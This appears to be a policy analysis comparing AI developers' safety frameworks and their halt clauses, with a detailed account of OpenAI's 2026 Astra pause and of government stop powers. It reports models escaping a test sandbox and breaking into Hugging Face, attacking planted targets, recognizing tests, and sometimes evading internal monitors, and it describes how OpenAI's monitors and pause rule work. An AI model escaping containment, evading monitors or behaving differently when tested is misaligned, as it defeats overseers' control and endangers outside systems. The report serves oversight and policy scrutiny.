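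METR found in December 2025 that nine of twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later. Whether its framework would still be counted depends on how one treats a promise that applies only when competitors are far behind or equally careful.

The table compares eight companies. The entries for Google DeepMind and the companies after it describe their frameworks as of December 2025.

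| Company | Release | Further development | What the stop depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Withdraw the model | Pause training of comparable models; delete weights it cannot protect | Missing safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay | Delay | Competitors' progress and safety measures |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Withhold at the "High" threshold | Halt at the "Critical" threshold | Safeguards, and standards that OpenAI writes |
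| Google DeepMind | Wait until the risk is acceptable | Wait until the risk is acceptable | Conditions that the company gives as examples |
| G42 | Restrict | Pause | Deployment safeguards for release, security for development |
| Meta | Do not release | Stop | Which of two risk levels the model reaches |
| Microsoft | Pause | Pause | A risk the company cannot sufficiently reduce |
| Amazon and xAI | Withhold | No stop | Safeguards at release |

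### Anthropic's promise until February 2026

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and later summarized it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The ASL-3 safeguards were mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

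Version 2.2 of the policy set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic did not have them ready.

1. Interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could approve substitutes that were quicker to set up but gave the same assurance. For example, the company might block some answers or move the weights to an isolated network.
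2. De-deployment. If these measures could not prevent misuse, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer customers a less capable one until the proper safeguards were ready.
3. Deletion. If the company could not protect the weights well enough, it would delete them.
4. A pause in training. Anthropic would not train another model of comparable or greater ability until it met the security standard. It would track the abilities of any model in pretraining and pause the run if they caught up.

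This stop clause was unusually complete, because it tied each act to a specific failure and set out when work could resume. Its main loophole was the interim measures, since the executives responsible for the company's revenue also decided whether a substitute was good enough. The pause in training also came rather late, because a run would stop only once the new model was about as capable as the old one. Anthropic might therefore delete a model it could not protect and still have a checkpoint of another that was about as capable.

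Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The only listed change excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic explained that the weapons risk came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That is plausible, though a thief who published the weights would have the same effect. The easier standard made deletion or a pause less likely.

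Anthropic met the standard, at what it later called a reasonable cost, so it never had to show that it would delete a model.

### What version 3 removed and kept

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026. Version 3 lists four capability thresholds and gives two sets of measures for each, one that Anthropic plans to take itself and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3 has no rule requiring Anthropic to withdraw a model, delete it or pause training if a safeguard is missing.

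Anthropic kept some firm commitments. It will maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It must also explain in regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the case for going ahead rests largely on how little the company adds to risks that others already create, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that helps choose the board. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic also grades itself publicly on the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says these are not hard commitments.

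The changelog in Anthropic's current version shows how the policy developed.

| Version | Effective | Change that bears on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between full assessments; no fixed margin between test results and a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds; no duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
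| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unconditional duty to stop; duties to delay that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
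| 3.4 | July 2026 | Automated research counts only if overall progress speeds up |

Several of these changes replaced a specific rule with a judgment. Anthropic usually says that the specific rules had become outdated or got in the way of good testing. In 2024, for example, Anthropic (2026) reported finishing one set of tests three days late under the old three-month rule, and said the delay had produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months. Such changes make compliance harder for outsiders to check, because they can easily see a missed deadline but can seldom tell whether a company has used good judgment.

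Version 3.4 was still current on December 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page. The company can revise the policy at any time with board approval, after consulting the Trust, and may publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

### When Anthropic must delay

The two remaining duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors and apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines by its ability to automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation, and the speedup seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

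| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good |
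| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing specific |

The last row is my reading of what the other three leave out, and it probably describes a close race better than they do.

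The appendix has no rule for a close race against a careless competitor, although Anthropic gave that danger as its reason for rewriting the policy.

The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap. A model that could design a new biological weapon would cross one of the policy's other thresholds, but neither duty to delay would apply unless the model could also automate research. Hacking ability has no threshold of its own, which helps explain why the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Since July, Anthropic has made clear that a steady overall rate of progress would not count as acceleration, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Google DeepMind may be an example, because its capability index has stayed steady despite the company's heavy use of AI for coding.

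The duty to delay can also end before the model is safe. If Anthropic needs six months to make its model safe but a competitor catches up after four, the duty lapses with two months of safety work left.

Both duties require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty favors continuing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether they apply. If every company adopted Anthropic's rule about careful competitors, each would have to match the others' care once they were all careful. But they could also all remain careless, because only a company with a clear lead would have to act first.

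The duty to delay "deployment" presumably covers the company's own use as well as public release, since Anthropic describes some models elsewhere in the policy as "internally deployed". The delay is to be "as needed", and Anthropic decides how much is needed.

### Arguments over the conditional promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, the safeguards for future models looked too demanding for one company, which Anthropic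 illustrated with RAND's finding about SL5.

Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for openly admitting that it might not keep its old promise.

Ambiguous tests are a weaker reason for removing the duty to stop. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the biological threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. The uncertainty mainly made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic also says the old policy pushed it to develop better safeguards by requiring them for training and launching models. Public goals may create less pressure, since a company can miss one and still launch.

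The argument about competitors is stronger. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. RogerDearnaley put numbers on a similar argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when your company builds very advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when someone else in the race does, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

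The result depends on how competitors respond. If your company has a chance p of getting there first by continuing, the chance of a good outcome is 0.6 + 0.2p. If stopping has a chance q of persuading the others to slow down too, and a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 percent, then stopping gives 0.6 + 0.3q. When p is one half, continuing gives 70 percent, and stopping does better if q is more than one third. The numbers are guesses, but the disagreement is about how likely a halt is to influence competitors, and someone who expects it to do so should be readier to halt alone.

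Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that his company greatly influences its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract employees and customers and other companies copy them. By that logic, other companies might copy a pause, but a pause is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than a new filter, and competitors have a strong incentive to use the time to catch up. Amodei also acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

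### The six-week delay in November 2026

Anthropic has since delayed training without a clear duty to do so. In the same essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

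Neither duty in the appendix obviously required the delay. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up. It seems more likely that Anthropic was acting on the sentence added in April, in which it said it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That sentence does not oblige the company to pause. Anthropic described it as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented a pause.

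News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had stopped. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) matched Amodei's description, but Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying pretraining will probably delay a later release too, but it does not by itself prevent Anthropic from selling a model it has already trained.

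A delay in pretraining also allows other kinds of training to continue. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Leaving the 50,000 rented chips in the earlier example idle for six weeks would cost $126 million, but using them for RL on an existing model would avoid most of that loss. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it may be, but how much a company loses depends on what it does in the meantime.

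The restart condition is also a matter of judgment. Amodei may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic may have more detailed rules by then, since it promised in its October roadmap a policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

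Amodei also makes a broader promise in his essay. He thinks a general pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He names no test or threshold for that change of belief.

### What OpenAI would halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, covers three kinds of ability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert design a new and highly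 dangerous biological weapon.

| Ability | Duties at High | Duty at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI specifies Critical standards |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

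OpenAI's rule on internal deployment applies only to cybersecurity, because a model that is good at hacking might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that limit what it can do. A model that gave every researcher the equivalent of a capable engineering assistant would reach the High level for self-improvement, but the table requires only security controls at that level. The internal deployment rule also gives no number for "large-scale".

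OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher. In cybersecurity, a model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In self-improvement, one sign is an AI agent that is a better research scientist than any human. Another is that, for several months, OpenAI's models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance every four weeks. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that pace, its models could improve by three generations before it halted.

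The instruction that applies at Critical begins "Until we have specified safeguards and security controls". Taken literally, this could allow OpenAI to resume once it has written the standards, even if it has not met them. Another passage partly prevents this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. Together, the passages require OpenAI to stop if it has no standards, and allow it to continue under adequate safeguards once it does. But OpenAI writes the standards itself and could do so quickly, so the halt might be very short.

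It is also unclear what "further development" includes. One section heading in the framework, "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", lists the two as separate activities. On that reading, OpenAI could stop training a Critical model and let its staff keep using it. The instruction also doesn't specify whether the company may train the model to be safer or start training a different one.

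OpenAI used a milder word when it had to apply the framework. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. This wording may be defensible because OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. But the framework also requires additional safeguards for a model that the company only forecasts will reach Critical.

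### The missing rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, 2026, it promised to rewrite it (also reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model but still linked to the 2025 framework.

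The rewrite does not appear to have come out by early December. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, but it was not a new version of the Preparedness Framework. The separate governance framework that OpenAI published in May did not replace it either. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

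The wording therefore remains as it was before OpenAI had a Critical model. A revision could specify what must happen to such a model's training, internal use and weights, and what evidence would allow work to resume. It could also weaken the instruction to halt, and outsiders will not know which until they see the text.

### Competitors and the final decision at OpenAI

OpenAI also has a competitor clause, which lets it lower its requirements for a kind of ability if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

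This is stricter than a general right to keep up with competitors, but the requirement to be "more protective" provides little protection if the competitor has almost no safeguards. The test of overall risk is similarly weak, because once one dangerous model is available, each company that adds another can argue that it has made little difference, even if together they have made a large one. Because the clause also covers Critical models, OpenAI could perhaps use it to lower the standards that a halted project must meet.

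OpenAI's framework requires safeguards but lets the company relax that requirement because of a competitor. Anthropic's framework requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. In a race with one careless competitor, OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its requirements, while Anthropic would have no duty to delay. Anthropic would still have to discuss its competitors in its risk report if it used them to justify going ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry.

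At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate, and it tries to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible". The company's leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and a board committee oversees these decisions. The leaders can therefore reject a recommendation to stop, and the framework doesn't let any outsider overrule them.

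### Other companies' clauses

In the version of its framework that METR compared, Google DeepMind instead described when it would consider a model's risk acceptable enough to continue developing or deploying it. If a model met none of these conditions, development or deployment should presumably wait. But the company gave the conditions as examples, so it could accept the risk for another reason and still comply. It also called for a review before large-scale internal use of some models, which is earlier than a review before release, though the company still had to decide what counted as large-scale.

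G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, committed to restricting a model's release if it could not achieve the necessary deployment safeguards, and to pausing further development if it could not achieve the necessary security. This makes sense because customers cause harm through access to a model, while the theft of a more capable model is a greater loss. But suppose a model is excellent at hacking and its weights are well protected, but any customer can get around its filters. G42 would have to restrict the model's release, but could keep making it better at hacking.

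Meta's framework had two risk levels. Meta would not release a model that reached the lower level, and it would stop developing one that reached the higher level. To reach the higher level, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta could not prevent with safeguards. The word "uniquely" leaves a loophole, because a dangerous model might not qualify if people could already cause the same catastrophe with a competitor's model.

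Microsoft's clause was the simplest. If the company found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, it would pause both development and deployment until it could. It would therefore have to stop developing and deploying the hacking model, unless it decided that imperfect filters were sufficient. Microsoft made that judgment itself, and it could avoid a pause by concluding that a better safeguard was within reach.

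Amazon's and xAI's commitments cover only deployment. Either company could keep training the hacking model and let staff use it without breaking its commitments, as long as it withheld the model from customers. Anyone who then stole the weights would get a more capable model than the one the company had considered too dangerous to release.

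## What did OpenAI stop in the summer of 2026, and what continued?

OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model had its first test in August 2026, when the company could no longer rule out that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks, delayed its largest planned RL run until August 28, and suspended Astra work that did not meet new security rules. Smaller training runs continued, and customers kept using the company's existing models. Astra went on sale on September 3, less than four weeks after the finding.

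### From the break-in to the release

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing all inference runs in its research clusters where a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. That stops most agents, but not a model that only answers in text. The company soon provided a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed its workloads (jobs such as a training run or a batch of tests) one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

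OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause covered some training for Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, probe them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend monitoring to more runs. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause. If it began soon after the incident, it was over or nearly over by the night of August 6, when the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI described the pause publicly on August 18. Earlier that month, Axios reported, a member of its technical staff had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

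On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and paused all internal activities that involved the model and did not yet meet stricter security rules. The rules required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitors that could trigger an interruption. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release. Members of Congress were stepping up work on an AI "kill switch" bill at the time, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026).

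The largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Mia Glaese, one of its safety leaders, told reporters that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Constantin.

OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later, and on September 1 it rated Astra Critical. In tests led by OpenAI's own experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. Outside tests by the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, according to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong. OpenAI could have used that result to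 argue for the lower High rating, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

The staged release began on September 3 with a limited set of organizations. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to all paying ChatGPT users, and to software developers, "over the coming days". OpenAI restricted only the strongest hacking abilities for longer, giving them to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. The federal government had tested Astra before the release and asked for no changes, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in the same LessWrong post.

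### Training, release, internal use and weights

| Act | What OpenAI stopped or restricted | Until when | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Training outside that group |
| Training | Its largest planned frontier RL run | August 28 | Smaller-scale training, including some of Astra |
| Training | Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on September 1 | The large run, once it had restarted |
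| Release | Sale of Astra | September 3, later for its strongest hacking abilities | Sale of existing models |
| Internal use | Frontier models in research clusters, if they could execute code or use internet tools | Job by job, as each met the new controls | Inference without those tools |
| Internal use | Astra work below the new security standard | Job by job | Astra work that met the standard |
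| Weights | Access to Astra's checkpoints, which OpenAI also encrypted | No end date | Storage and use of the weights |

OpenAI never announced a pause in pretraining. It did not freeze or delete any model's weights or withdraw a released model. One of the two models in the July break-in was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just put on sale, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Customers could keep using Sol, and OpenAI had a reason for allowing it. The company had switched off its normal safeguards for the test, and when it later tried the safeguards it used for customers at the time, it concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

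Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared OpenAI's measures with Anthropic's and concluded that "neither is stopping."

Most of the measures addressed the danger that had appeared in July, a model doing harm from inside the company. They did less to slow research. Willison (2026) noted that an internal version of Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems by August 1. After August 7, researchers could keep using the model wherever the new controls were in place.

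OpenAI also changed how Astra models enter internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before staff in general can use it as a coding agent. These rules resemble the 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced for Mythos Preview, and they will remain in force after the pause ends.

### What the pause cost

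Monitoring is the only overhead OpenAI has publicly measured. In its new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and examine its actions. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitors, though the share varies a lot between jobs.

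The monitoring uses much less than 20 percent of the company's computing. If 10,000 chips are running monitored agents, the monitors need about 2,000 more. In an RL run, other chips adjust the weights and need no monitoring. If the chips that run the model make up 60 percent of the total, monitoring adds about 12 percent to the computing needed for the run. Unlike the two-week pause, this extra use of computing continues. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

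The money pays for a small stop rule that is at least partly automatic. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is far more definite than the instruction to halt in the company's framework, because it has a trigger, a deadline and a default, but an agent could still do a lot in the hour or so it allows.

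OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security measures, but gave no total. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in probably took $4 million to $15 million of computing. That estimate does not include the pause. Leaving 100,000 rented chips idle for two weeks would cost $84 million at the price assumed earlier, but OpenAI's chips were not all idle, so the delay probably mattered more than the rent. OpenAI has not said when its largest run was due to start. Even if it was due in the week of the company's disclosure in late July, the hold lasted less than six weeks.

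OpenAI warned that its safeguards may slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running in a customer's own software stops. Defenders also had to wait for Astra's best cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin defended the restriction to reporters by saying the same abilities could help attackers.

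### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the duty began and what counts as specifying the standards.

Some critics thought the duty had begun in July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the unreleased model involved in the break-in looked "awfully like" a Critical one. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, agreed that it did on a plain reading of the framework, but pointed out that the framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels", which the break-in might not have demonstrated. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

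A model can also reach Critical without meeting the severity wording, by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Under that criterion, the rating would depend on whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was novel. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. On August 7 it said it had rated its previous models High, naming GPT-5.6 Sol but not the unreleased model that had taken part in the break-in.

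If OpenAI was right about July, the halt clause did not require the two-week RL pause. The pause followed an incident and probably began before the Astra finding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a broader reason when he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". According to Axios, he also told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Misalignment alone does not trigger the halt clause, so on this account OpenAI did more in July than its framework required.

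OpenAI can be said to have complied in Astra's case if the duty to halt applies separately to each activity and ends for that activity once it meets the standard. On August 7, as soon as it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the company listed the controls such a model needed and paused whatever fell short of them. On this reading, the remaining Astra work could continue because it met those controls. By September 1, when OpenAI formally designated the model, the new requirements were in place, and the company had judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

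The opposite reading rests on the words "halt further development", which contain no exception for well-guarded training. On this reading, development stops until the standards exist, and it is doubtful that they existed on August 7. The framework's appendix describes controls only for High models, and OpenAI had not published the update it expected to make before any model became Critical. The August 7 list included types of control but not how strong each had to be. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks. Some Astra training was going on at the time, so OpenAI may have been training the model while it was still writing the rules for that training.

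OpenAI could reply that it had not yet designated Astra Critical. That is a partial defense. Under the framework, a forecast is enough to require extra safeguards, but the table lists the instruction to halt under the threshold itself. Outsiders also disagreed about when OpenAI made the determination. Forlini reported on August 18 that the company had found Astra to be Critical, whereas OpenAI wrote in its announcement that day that Astra "may" be.

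The company's records could settle most of this.

| What the records would show | OpenAI complied if | OpenAI did not comply if |
|---|---|---|
| When tests first pointed to Critical | No result did so before early August | An earlier result did, for Astra or the unreleased July model, and development went on |
| When OpenAI finished its Critical standards | A dated document existed by August 7 | It finished them later, while Astra's training continued |
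| Which runs changed Astra's weights in the meantime | None did, or all of them met finished standards | Some went ahead under unfinished standards |
| Who reviewed the large run | Reviewers found its controls sufficient before August 28 | The review came afterward or found serious gaps |

These records should exist, because the framework requires OpenAI to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. It also lets employees request a summary. On the public evidence, I think OpenAI has a good case for the period after it restarted the large run, if the requirements were in place as it says. Its case is weaker for the first weeks of August, when it let some Astra training continue under standards it seems not to have finished.

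At least some of that training had a sensible purpose, since a complete halt would have prevented OpenAI from using smaller runs to test its safeguards. This is a good reason for an exemption, but the rule OpenAI had published did not contain one.

A Critical standard might also count as "specified" even if it were as general as the High standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, called even the High standard "super vague" and objected that nobody could judge a level of security from such general principles.

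An earlier dispute shows that the framework is open to interpretation. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cyber capabilities. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently for long periods. That phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. The Midas Project's founder argued to Nolan that the models in the July break-in, which had reportedly operated for days on their own, met the condition anyway.

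Other outsiders cared less about the wording. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign because companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than commit to a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was genuine and that more researchers would have left without it. But he warned that market pressure and the difficulty of checking alignment from within a company would determine how long such efforts last. By then OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, and in July it had dissolved its preparedness team, according to Constantin.

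### Who restarted the large run?

OpenAI's September 1 announcement says only that "we restarted" the run. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, with or without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse the decision. Altman or a delegate therefore presumably approved the restart, but OpenAI did not say who did or mention an outside review.

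OpenAI's only stated reason for restarting the run was that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It announced the restart four days after it happened and published no test results for the run's environment. It did publish results for Astra. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted other targets nearby to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

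This is encouraging evidence about Astra, but the restarted run was meant to train future versions of it. The LessWrong post also objects that a sudden fall to zero may mean a model has learned to recognize tests. On a set of tasks that were not originally tests, Astra remarked 9.6 percent of the time that it was being tested, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. OpenAI later added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

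The evidence on monitoring is also mixed. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to sabotage something. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules on its own. But monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI strengthened before restarting the run, and later versions may be even harder to monitor.

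The restarted work seems to have produced results quickly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a new internal model "since August 28" and that this model was significantly more capable than Astra. The date matches the restart, although OpenAI did not say that the restarted run was the one that produced this model. On September 1, researchers set groups of agents powered by the model to work on famous open problems in mathematics. By September 5, a group of about 10,000 agents had solved one of them, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move.

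The LessWrong post concludes that pauses in training will not mean much if a company can get a generation ahead of Astra in days. "In days" probably overstates how fast the model was built. RL starts from a model that has already been pretrained, so if this was the restarted run, the eight days cover only a late stage of training.

A stronger objection in the same post is that OpenAI could not have known, after a few days of training, whether such a model was aligned. The agents could execute code and read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI says it kept them isolated and monitored throughout. These safeguards may well have been adequate, but within days of the restart the company was running thousands of agents on a model stronger than the one that had worried it in August. OpenAI now requires a period of restricted access before staff use Astra models as coding agents, but this rule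 may not have applied because the company described the project as an evaluation.

OpenAI has since given Astra more independent work. On September 29, it updated the system card with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). That model may have come from the restarted run, but the dates alone do not establish this. OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether it resumed the smaller experimental runs that it was still holding back on September 1.

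## What can governments order a developer to stop?

OpenAI decided when to pause Astra's training and when to restart it. Governments had few ways to force either decision, because most of their powers over AI concern the sale of a model. None of the AI laws in the EU, California and New York clearly lets an official order a training run to stop. A judge might be able to order a stop in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and a bill in Congress would let federal officials shut down a model after an incident.

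| Instrument | Acts it reaches | Who triggers a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Sale in the EU | European Commission | In force; enforceable since August 2 |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | Development, sale and use | The developer | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework covers | The developer | In force since January 1 |
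| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus any work on a model without a filed disclosure statement | The developer | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Possibly training, testing and internal use | A judge | Pending |
| US export controls | Access by foreign nationals | Commerce Department | Used in June, lifted June 30 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Inference and user access | Homeland Security | A bill |

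### The EU's power over sales

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take a general-purpose model off the European market. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. It may also ask the developer to comply with the Act's ordinary duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it at EU level.

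Although this is called a "request", a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case, so a dispute might end with the developer adding a filter instead of withdrawing the model.

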